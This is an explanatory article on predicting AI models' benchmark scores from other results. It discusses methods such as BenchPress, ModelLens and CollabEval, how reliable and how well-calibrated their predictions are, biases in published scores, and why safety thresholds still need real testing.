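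Scores have also risen sharply from one OpenAI model to another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, reports that average success on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On challenges involving real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenges at the elite level.

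Extending a trend would avoid predicting zero forever, but the trend can change too. AISI also estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long human experts take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections.

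## Does what is learned in one modality carry over to another?

A new model may work in a different modality (a kind of data, such as text, images, speech or video) from the models in the pool. For example, someone with a good predictor for language models may want to use it for speech recognisers. Researchers who say that a method works across modalities can be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own experiment. They may mean that the method works if it is trained afresh in each modality, or that one predictor trained on several modalities together works in all of them. The most ambitious claim is that a predictor works in a modality that was missing from its training data.

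| Claim | Training data | Test data | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable method | one modality at a time | the same modality | the best other method there |
| Shared predictor | several modalities together | each of them | a predictor trained on that modality alone |
| Transfer | other modalities only | the missing modality | a method that needs no records from it |

The comparison matters most for a predictor shared across modalities. It may rank speech recognisers well only because its training data contains plenty of speech results. To find out whether the text and image results helped, it has to be compared with a version trained only on speech results.

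### Training the same method again

MetaEvaluator had the smallest error on both Text2SQL (3.66 points) and image classification (3.76), which is good evidence that the method is reusable. But Pham and colleagues don't say whether the same shared weights produced both results. They describe one corpus and one training procedure, and list the reference models only in their code repository. They also report no test in which a predictor trained on Text2SQL models estimates the accuracy of image classifiers, or the reverse.

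Even if one set of weights did serve both tasks, it might have learned them separately. A Text2SQL model can't classify images, so each reference model's records come from a single modality. Its context vector could indicate which one, in which case the shared network would behave like two predictors.

It would be fairly easy to test transfer by training the shared weights on Text2SQL alone, fitting context vectors for image classifiers on the labelled images, and measuring the error. An error near 3.76 points would mean that most of what the weights learned from queries also applies to images. If it were near 9.74, the error of the Top-k baseline, the Text2SQL training would have added little.

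The published results are also surprisingly similar in the two modalities. Eight methods appear in both comparisons, and each method's average error differs by less than 0.7 points between them. Writing database queries and labelling photographs have little in common, so an independent test in either modality would be valuable.

Matrix completion has also worked on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 108 of these models on 176 datasets from 36 benchmarks, then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. They used matrix factorisation to generate hundreds of plausible versions of the completed table, rather than just one, and treated a prediction as uncertain if it varied a lot between versions. Measuring the most uncertain scores first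 reduced the error much faster than measuring scores at random. This could save a lot of time. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 20 hours on one A100 graphics card to complete 50 benchmarks, and about three times as long if the benchmarks use video.

Factorisation beat the simpler methods whenever more than 10% of the cells were known. With fewer, the basic version did worse than guessing the average score. In a table this wide, 10% means about 18 scores per model, so the method isn't suited to a model with only a few results. Zhao and colleagues improved the predictions for sparse tables by using facts about each model, such as its size, its family and its image encoder (the component that turns a picture into numbers). All models that use the CLIP encoder, for instance, share some of their learned numbers.

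The best version of a method can change with the modality. In the earlier study of 72 language models, a small neural network slightly outperformed plain factorisation, but Zhao and colleagues found that factorisation worked better than neural networks on their data. They suggest that the networks needed more data.

### From images to video

Two related systems show how much researchers may have to rebuild for a new modality. Both choose an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. A self-driving car might use one to detect unfamiliar camera images. Different detectors work best on different data, and users usually have no labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs to test them on.

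Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MetaOOD*, measured how 11 detectors performed on pairs of image datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar. They converted short text descriptions of the datasets and detectors into numbers, then trained a set of decision trees to predict each detector's score from those numbers. For a new pair, MetaOOD picks the detector with the highest predicted score. On 24 test pairs, it made significantly better choices than each of 11 other selection methods. All the datasets consisted of images, and text was used only to describe the datasets and detectors.

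Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *M3OOD*, extended the approach to video combined with optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves between frames. They kept the decision trees but trained them from scratch, with nine detectors and five video datasets. They also replaced the text descriptions of the datasets with the outputs of a video-recognition network and hand-designed measurements such as colourfulness and motion. They argue that differences between modalities require a specialised approach.

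M3OOD had the best average rank across 12 test scenarios, but its advantage over two of the ten alternatives, ARGOSMART and ALORS, was not statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.13). Judging from the p-values, M3OOD's choices seem to have been as good as theirs in about half the scenarios or more, and usually better in the rest. When methods differ in so few scenarios, even a consistently better one may not show a statistically significant advantage.

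Asking a language model to choose a detector worked much better on images than on video. On images, GPT-4o mini was among the three best selection methods, and it recommended the same detector, Openmax, every time. Openmax wasn't one of the nine detectors in the video study, where GPT-4o mini did significantly worse than M3OOD.

MetaOOD's original design might have been easier to transfer because a text description can be written for a video dataset as well as for an image dataset. Six detectors appear in both studies, so one could give descriptions of the video datasets to the image-trained version and see how well it ranks those six. Neither paper reports this test.

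The published scores do allow a cruder test, which is to rank the six detectors by their average score on images and check whether the order is the same on video. The scores are AUCs multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Average on 45 image pairs | Average on 12 video pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| MaxLogit | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| Energy | 85.9 | 83.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.3 | 79.1 |
| MSP | 83.4 | 82.4 |
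| KNN | 81.1 | 88.0 |

ViM is the best of the six detectors on both images and video, so choosing the best detector on images would have worked for video. The rest of the ranking carries over poorly. KNN rises from last on images to second on video, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.33, which could easily arise by chance with six detectors.

KNN's low average on images comes almost entirely from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. KNN scores about 64 when the familiar dataset is ImageNet and 98 when it is Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Without the ImageNet pairs, KNN would rank second on images too. Changing the dataset within one modality can therefore matter more than changing the modality.

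### One predictor for text, images and speech

ModelLens is a shared predictor, trained on text, image and speech records together. Cai and colleagues report its weighted Kendall's tau on the 609 new datasets separately for each type of task.

| Type of task | Datasets | ModelLens | ZAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 25 | 0.832 | 0.053 |
| Matching translated sentences | 116 | 0.781 | 0.150 |
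| Classification | 148 | 0.779 | 0.407 |
| Question answering | 13 | 0.677 | 0.075 |
| Clustering | 34 | 0.673 | 0.368 |
| Classifying pairs | 13 | 0.625 | 0.342 |
| Rating sentence similarity | 56 | 0.615 | 0.375 |
| Text generation | 84 | 0.602 | 0.099 |
| Retrieval | 71 | 0.578 | 0.337 |
| Labelling words | 9 | 0.560 | −0.331 |
| Reordering search results | 14 | 0.499 | 0.251 |

ModelLens beats ZAP on every type of task. However, the table's rows average about 0.69 per dataset, below the overall figure of 0.745. Even perfect rankings on the 26 datasets missing from the table would raise that average only to 0.71, so the two figures must be averaged differently. Perhaps the overall figure gives less weight to datasets with many models.

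The table provides less evidence about modalities than the mix of training data might suggest. Speech recognition is the only row that is clearly not text. There is no separate row for images, although some of the classification datasets may contain them. The earlier tau of 0.37 on eight image datasets isn't directly comparable, because each dataset had only about ten models.

Cai and colleagues say that ModelLens does best where rankings follow general patterns of size and family, and worst where models specialise narrowly, as in retrieval. They also found that families of speech models differ relatively little in performance, so size must matter more than family for speech. Speech datasets may also resemble each other closely, with many differing only in language or recording conditions. If so, the speech records alone could be enough to produce a tau of 0.832.

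The paper doesn't compare ModelLens with versions trained on one modality. If a speech-only version did equally well on the 25 speech datasets, then the records from other modalities would not have improved the speech rankings, though pooling would still be convenient because one system can serve everyone.

ModelLens seems to keep modalities partly separate. When Cai and colleagues plotted models and datasets by the numbers ModelLens had learned for them, text, image and multimodal entries formed different clusters. The models closest to MMMU, a test with questions about pictures, were strong multimodal ones. When the plot used only the written descriptions, the clusters mostly disappeared and one of MMMU's nearest neighbours was DeBERTa-MNLI, a text classifier.

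This suggests that transfer may be poor, because ModelLens would have to rely mostly on descriptions for a modality with no records. Cai and colleagues warn that recommendations across modalities remain difficult where leaderboards have few results.

### A perfect ranking by one metric

Cai and colleagues also tested ModelLens on RSVLM-QA, a new benchmark of satellite and aerial images. ModelLens ranked vision-language models by predicted captioning quality, and eight of the models had measured scores. METEOR and BLEU-1 both compare a caption with a human-approved one, but METEOR also credits synonyms and different forms of the same word.

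| Model, in ModelLens's order | METEOR | BLEU-1 | Place by BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2 | 31.65 | 42.90 | 2 |
| InternVL3 | 29.49 | 33.36 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 28.83 | 43.73 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5 | 28.67 | 41.96 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.39 | 42.59 | 3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 22.99 | 36.76 | 5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.91 | 31.91 | 7 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.65 | 13.59 | 8 |

ModelLens's ranking matches the METEOR ranking exactly. Random guessing would do this about once in 40,000 attempts, but that is a weak comparison because anyone who knows these models would rank the three older ones last. The third, fourth and fifth models are within half a METEOR point of each other, so their exact order may be partly luck.

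Qwen2-VL is the best model by BLEU-1, and InternVL3 falls from second to sixth. Kendall's tau drops from 1 to 0.57 with BLEU-1 and to 0.36 with ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap. ModelLens takes the metric as an input, so it could have produced a separate ranking for each metric, but the paper gives a single ranking and doesn't say which metric it was for.

Cai and colleagues present this case as evidence of cross-modal transfer, but the training records already included vision-language models and datasets. The case is better evidence that ModelLens can handle a new dataset in a familiar modality.

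### What could block transfer?

One obstacle for MetaEvaluator is that its shift descriptors depend on each model's hidden vectors. If an image model showed the same shift as in the earlier example, but its hidden vectors had values ten times larger, the Wasserstein distance would rise from 3.16 to 31.6 and the Fréchet part, in its textbook form, from 8 to 800. The Mahalanobis part would stay the same because it divides by the training spread. A predictor trained on the smaller values could be badly wrong on the larger ones, even though the shift is equally serious.

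The context vector may correct for some of this, since language models also differ in the size of their vectors. Encoding every model's written answers with BERT would put the vectors on a common scale, but an image classifier's answer is only a label such as "cat". The encodings would reflect a change in how often each label appears, but would show little of the change if the pictures became blurred.

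Another problem is that a higher score is better on some metrics, such as accuracy, and worse on others, such as the word error rate often used in speech recognition. Standardising the scores removes differences in scale but leaves the direction unchanged, and the ModelLens paper doesn't mention reversing scores for which lower is better. A predictor could learn each metric's direction from past records, but it would have no records for a metric used only in the missing modality.

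Zhao and colleagues convert between metrics with a straight line. A model and a dataset together give one number, x, and the predicted score on metric s is

score = w_s × x + b_s

If x is 0.6, accuracy might be 100 × 0.6 = 60, while BLEU might be 50 × 0.6 − 5 = 25. A negative w_s can represent an error rate, which falls as x rises. Because every metric for a given dataset depends on the same x, the formula ranks the models in the same order on every metric, or in exactly the reverse order. It therefore couldn't reproduce the captioning table, where InternVL3 is second on one metric and sixth on another. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that metrics may not follow a straight line.

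Matrix completion also needs models with scores in both modalities. Suppose a table contains only text models with text scores and image models with image scores, and each predicted score is a model's strength times a number for the test. An image model with strength 0.5 would then have a predicted score of 0.6, or 60%, on an image test with the number 1.2. Doubling every image model's strength and halving every image test's number would fit the image scores equally well, since 1.0 × 0.6 is also 60%.

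Suppose a new multimodal model has only text scores, which give it a strength of 0.8. Its predicted score on the image test is 96% with the first set of numbers and 48% with the second. The existing scores can't show which set is right. One multimodal model with scores on both kinds of test would be enough to set the scale, but learning how closely the two abilities are related would take many. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 could be used for this because they are in Zhao and colleagues' matrix and have many published text scores.

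The hardest obstacle may be that performance depends on different things in different modalities. An image encoder can greatly affect how well a vision-language model performs, but text-only models have no image encoder, so their results can't be used to tell which encoders are good. A model's family predicts its performance well in question answering and image classification, but less well in speech.

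To test transfer in ModelLens, someone could remove every speech record, retrain the model and have it rank the speech recognisers, much as Cai and colleagues did with the 13 language-model families. The ranking would probably be poor with the current design, because ID dropout trains a substitute for an unknown model or dataset but not for an unknown task or metric. The inputs for speech recognition and word error rate would therefore keep their arbitrary starting values. Hiding tasks and metrics at random during training, as ID dropout already does with model and dataset identities, would make the test fairer.

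## When can a predicted score stand in for a measured one?

A predicted score is good enough when its likely error wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a company needs a model that scores at least 60 on a coding benchmark, and BenchPress predicts 85 for one candidate and 62 for another. BenchPress has a median error of about 4.6 points when given half of a model's known scores. The company can reasonably shortlist the first candidate without running the benchmark, but the second candidate's predicted score is too close to 60 to tell whether it qualifies.

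Ranking models with similar scores is even harder. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median error of 4.63 points would mean a standard deviation of about 6.9. Comparing one model's predicted score with another's measured score would then rank the two correctly 93% of the time if their true scores were 10 points apart, but only 61% of the time if they were 2 points apart. If both scores were predicted, both could be wrong, and these figures would drop to 85% and 58%.

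Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted the hidden ones. They then compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, using a predicted score for at least one model in each pair.

| Gap between true scores | Pairs | Right order (median benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap except a tie | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
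| At least 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |

About 77% of the pairs are at least five points apart, so most of the comparisons are fairly easy. Accuracy on the closer pairs can be estimated roughly from the table. If the percentages applied to all the pairs together, BenchPress would put about 494,000 in the right order, including 418,000 of those at least five points apart. That leaves 76,000 correct out of 136,000 closer pairs, or 56%. The published percentages are medians across benchmarks, so this estimate could be off by several points, but BenchPress probably does little better than chance on models with close scores.

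Predicted rankings are less accurate when a developer has run only a few benchmarks. Predictions from five probes chosen to give the best rankings put 86.3% of pairs at least five points apart in the right order, or 84.5% if all five probes had to be cheap. With GPQA Diamond alone, the figure was 78.9%. The results would probably be worse for new models, as with the probe sets chosen to minimise error.

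A shortlist based on predicted scores also needs to include some extra models, because the predictions miss some of the best ones. On the median benchmark, the predicted top 10% of models included 72% of the real top 10%, and the predicted top 30% included 84% of the real top 30%. The average benchmark in the matrix has scores for about 20 models, so the top 10% is about two models.

### Which predictions are more reliable?

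BenchPress's typical percentage error is about 40 times larger for some models than for others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might explain why error varies between models and between benchmarks. The table lists the factors with a clear link to error and three of the factors without one.

| | Error is smaller when | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | models' scores are close together; many models have taken it; another benchmark closely tracks it | other benchmarks in the same category |
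| Model | it is a reasoning model; it scores highly; another model has a very similar profile; many of its scores are known; the pool includes recent models | its size; other models from the same developer |

Some of these links are only correlations, but the researchers tested others by removing data and measuring the change in prediction error. The error rose when they hid every benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target, but hiding all the benchmarks in the target's category made no detectable difference. A maths score can therefore be predictable without any other maths scores, as long as some benchmark in the matrix ranks models similarly.

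The result for developers is less clear. The effect of hiding a developer's other models on percentage error narrowly missed significance (p = 0.011, with a cut-off of 0.01), so it would be wrong to conclude that those models don't matter.

High-scoring models are easier to predict in this matrix because most of them have close peers among its many strong recent models. However, predictors often fail on models stronger than any in the pool.

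Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to predict the size of BenchPress's error on each score. Its inputs include most of the factors above and the disagreement among 15 predictions of the same score, made with different methods and settings. The risk of a large error is probably low if those predictions all fall between 68 and 72, and high if they range from 50 to 80.

BenchPress can also show the risk as a trust probability, the chance that the prediction is within a chosen distance of the true score. For example, if 80 of 100 past predictions with similar risk were within five points of the true score, a new prediction with that risk gets a trust probability of 80%.

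Sorting predictions by risk works well. The median error was 1.83 points for the most trusted 20% of predictions and 3.10 points for the most trusted 60%. However, some of these predictions may be of little use. If every model scores between 94 and 97 on a benchmark, a guess of 95 can't be off by more than two points, but it gives almost no information about how the models differ.

The figure of 1.83 may also be too low. The researchers made about 20,000 test predictions from only 2,604 known scores, so they must have hidden most scores in several rounds of testing. When training the network, they left out one round at a time, but the remaining rounds seem to include errors on many of the same scores as the round left out.

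### Turning past errors into an interval

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build a prediction interval, without assuming a bell curve. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the usual version, which sets aside some known cases for calibration. Here is a small example:

1. Predict nine scores that the predictor hasn't seen, then compare them with the measured scores. Suppose the errors are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 15 points.
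2. Choose how often the interval should contain the true score, say 80% of the time.
3. Multiply that share by the number of errors plus one, and round up. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth smallest error, which is 8 points.
4. Put that distance on both sides of the new prediction. If the prediction is 62, the interval is 54 to 70.

For 90%, the rule picks the ninth error, and the interval widens to 47 to 77.

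This works because the new error is equally likely to fall in any of ten places among the nine old ones: below the smallest, between any two neighbours, or above the largest. Only two of those places are above the eighth error, so the interval fails at most 20% of the time.

The argument assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it is like another random draw from the same group. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) states the same condition for its own guarantee. A model from an unfamiliar family may not meet it. If its errors were typically twice as large, they would look like 2, 4, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 30. An interval of 8 points either way would then contain only five of the nine true scores, or 56% instead of 80%.

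BenchPress gives wider intervals to predictions with higher estimated risk. It divides each past error by the estimated risk of that prediction, finds the value that 90% of these ratios fall below, and multiplies that value by the risk of the new prediction. If the value is 2.5, a prediction with a risk of 2 gets an interval of 5 points either way, and one with a risk of 6 gets 15.

The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 70 would typically have an interval from 56.5 to 83.5. That is narrow enough to rule out a very weak model but too wide to choose between two good ones. The 80% intervals are about 20 points wide, and the 95% intervals are about 35.

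Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a separate test on 23 benchmarks with many known scores to check how often the 80% intervals contained the true score. The intervals did so between 79.8% and 80.0% of the time, whether they revealed 5 or 20 other models' scores on the target benchmark. The median interval width fell from 32 to 23 points as they revealed more scores.

This is good evidence that the method works on benchmarks left out of the calibration. It is weaker evidence for the 90% intervals, which depend on rarer and larger errors. It is also weaker evidence for new models, because the models in the test also supplied errors for the calibration. An overall rate of 80% can also hide differences between groups of models. The intervals could contain the measured score 90% of the time for familiar models and 50% of the time for a smaller number of unusual ones.

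It helps if intervals widen for unfamiliar cases. *SCALES* (2026), which is separate from *Scales++*, describes an evaluation pipeline with a similar adjustment. When its developers randomly changed 20%, 40% or 60% of the input features, the intervals widened as the inputs became less familiar. But the altered inputs were synthetic and had no true outcomes, so this doesn't show that the intervals widened enough.

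MetaEvaluator does not yet provide calibrated prediction intervals, though they are a goal. Pham and colleagues report 95% intervals for its average error, so more test cases would narrow these intervals without making any single prediction more accurate.

If MetaEvaluator's errors followed a bell curve, its average error of 3.66 points on Text2SQL would give a 90% prediction interval of about 7.5 points either way.

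Pham and colleagues could add conformal intervals by leaving out one reference model at a time and recording the error in its predicted score. They would need at least nine models for a 90% interval, because with fewer, the rank of the error that sets the interval's width would exceed the number of errors recorded. Testing one model on many datasets wouldn't replace testing many models, since the errors for one model probably have a common cause.

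### Correcting predictions with a few measurements

AIPW, the method that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt recommended for stronger models, uses a small sample of real results to correct a large number of predictions. It adds the mean error on the sample (actual minus predicted) to the mean prediction. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a developer runs a new model on 100 of them, chosen at random. A predictor based on older models expects the new model to get 74% right over all 1,000 questions and 75% right on the sample. The model gets 81% of the sample right, which is 6 points more than predicted, so the corrected estimate for the whole benchmark is 80%.

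The predictor was 6 points too low on the sample, so the developer adds 6 points to its overall prediction:

estimate = mean prediction + mean measured error = 74 + (81 − 75) = 80%

Filling in the 900 missing answers with uncorrected predictions would give 74.6%, which is too low because the predictor underestimates this model on those questions too. The corrected estimate removes this bias even if the predictor is poor.

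A better predictor gives a more precise estimate. For a model that answers about 80% of questions correctly, a plain average over 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the real results across questions, the best version of the correction would reduce this to about 3.3 points. A plain average would need about 148 questions to be as precise.

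### CollabEval

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) gets its predictions from matrix completion. The matrix has a column for each question instead of each benchmark, and most of its rows contain the results of older models. The new model answers only a random sample of the questions, and CollabEval predicts its results on the rest.

CollabEval measures its prediction error on answers it didn't use to make the predictions, because otherwise the error would look too small. To do this, it divides the measured answers into ten groups, hides one group at a time, and predicts the hidden answers from everything else. It also gives the predictions less weight if they are only weakly related to the real answers. If they are unrelated, the estimate becomes the plain average, so with a large enough sample CollabEval is at least as precise as the plain average.

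Fisch and colleagues tested it on five collections of results, which covered following instructions, multiple-choice knowledge, answering questions with supporting evidence, translation into 55 languages, and fixing software. The method's 90% intervals contained the true average close to 90% of the time. When only a small share of the questions had been run, the intervals were on average over 20% narrower than the usual ones, and over 30% narrower for answering questions with evidence.

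On average, CollabEval needed about 45% of the questions to match the precision of a plain average over 60% of them. Using a quarter fewer questions is useful, but it is a much smaller saving than running five benchmarks instead of 133. The gain is limited because individual answers are hard to predict. Both this saving and the narrower intervals are about what you would expect if the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real results.

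Filling in the missing answers without a correction did not give valid intervals, and it sometimes made the estimates worse than a plain average.

Models with similar scores are easier to compare when they answer the same questions. Suppose one model scores 80% and the other 78%, each on 100 questions. If the models answer different questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 points. If they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points, because an easy or hard sample affects both models. CollabEval reduced the width of intervals for such differences by more than 30% compared with separate random samples, but part of that reduction comes from using the same questions.

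CollabEval also depends less on a good reference pool than an uncorrected predictor does. When Fisch and colleagues used only the lowest-scoring older models as the reference pool, the intervals remained valid but narrowed less.

The correction is hard to apply to BenchPress. Its five probes aren't a random sample of the 133 benchmarks, so the average error on them may differ a lot from the error on the others. CollabEval also requires older models' results on each question, which public records rarely include, as Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Every Eval Ever*.

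### What the public scores measure

Predictors learn from published scores, which depend not only on the model but also on the evaluation harness, the software that presents the questions, runs the model and marks its answers. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different harnesses.

Agents' scores depend even more on the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, with one standard set of tools and 55.4% with Claude Code. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions with 24 configurations and found that changing only the configuration could change which of the top two models scored higher.

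*dQwen3.5* (2026) reran rival models and compared 18 results with the published scores. The median difference was about two points, but two coding scores differed by roughly 13. Copying a published score therefore also carries some risk of a large error, so predictions with a median error of 4.6 points should be judged against the error in copied scores, not against perfect measurement.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models copied at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results and found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

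Outsiders often can't find the reason for a difference. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

It isn't clear how many of the scores behind BenchPress come from the models' own developers. Roughly half come from other sources, according to the text of the paper by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, but a figure caption attributes about four in five to developers' own materials. Both could be right if the caption also counts scores that developers published for rivals' models.

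A predictor learns any bias in the scores it is trained on. If developers choose settings that add five points to their own models' scores, BenchPress will tend to predict the higher score. A held-out test won't detect the problem, since the hidden scores have the same bias. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress predicts the score a model would have in the public record rather than the score it would get in a controlled test.

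Selective reporting could cause a larger error. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the best six. Compared with similar models, the new model scores 4 points higher on those six and 6 points lower on the other four. A prediction based only on the published scores would put it about 4 points higher on the missing four too, which is 10 points too high. Nobody knows how often this happens, because finding out would require the unpublished scores, but Reuel and colleagues find that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations.

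Leaked test questions can spread errors in a similar way. If a model has trained on the questions in one of the probes, its score on that probe will be too high, and so will the predictions for related benchmarks. Running a benchmark instead of predicting its score can help reveal a leak. Suppose a model's other scores suggest 62 on a benchmark, but it gets 85. It may have a special strength there, or it may have seen the questions, and either possibility is a reason to look more closely. A developer who accepted the prediction of 62 without running the benchmark would not see the gap.

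### Why safety thresholds need real tests

An average score can hide the failures that matter most for safety. Suppose two models each refuse 980 of 1,000 harmful requests. One answers 20 requests for mild insults, and the other answers 20 requests for help with a biological weapon. Both score 98%, so even a perfect prediction of the score would not distinguish them.

Rare failures barely affect a model's average score. A model that gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 requests scores 99.9%, 0.1 points below a model that never does. BenchPress's median error is 46 times as large as that difference. The correction in CollabEval doesn't solve this problem, because it also estimates an average.

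A small real test can miss the problem too. If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 requests, a test of 200 random requests has an 82% chance of finding no failures. Testers need about 3,000 requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, so testers have to search for weaknesses instead of just sampling typical requests.

A new kind of failure is even harder to predict because the matrix has no column for it. An existing column also helps little if every earlier model has the same score, as with the expert hacking tasks that no model had completed before April 2025.

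Existing safety scores may also be unusually hard to infer from other results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the single best predictor of each benchmark and found a median correlation of 0.97. The lowest correlation was 0.62, between the safety tests in a collection called OLMES and their best predictor, a coding benchmark. This is only one set of safety tests, and many of the high correlations are based on just a few models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a capable model will also do well on safety.

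Suppose a policy requires a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, and BenchPress predicts 97%. With an interval of typical width, the true figure could be as low as 83.5%, so this can't show that the model meets the requirement. The prediction might still help a developer decide what to test first. A high predicted score for hacking skill, for example, would be a good reason to run the real test early, but a low one wouldn't justify skipping it. An unnecessary test wastes some time and money, while a missed danger could do serious harm after release.
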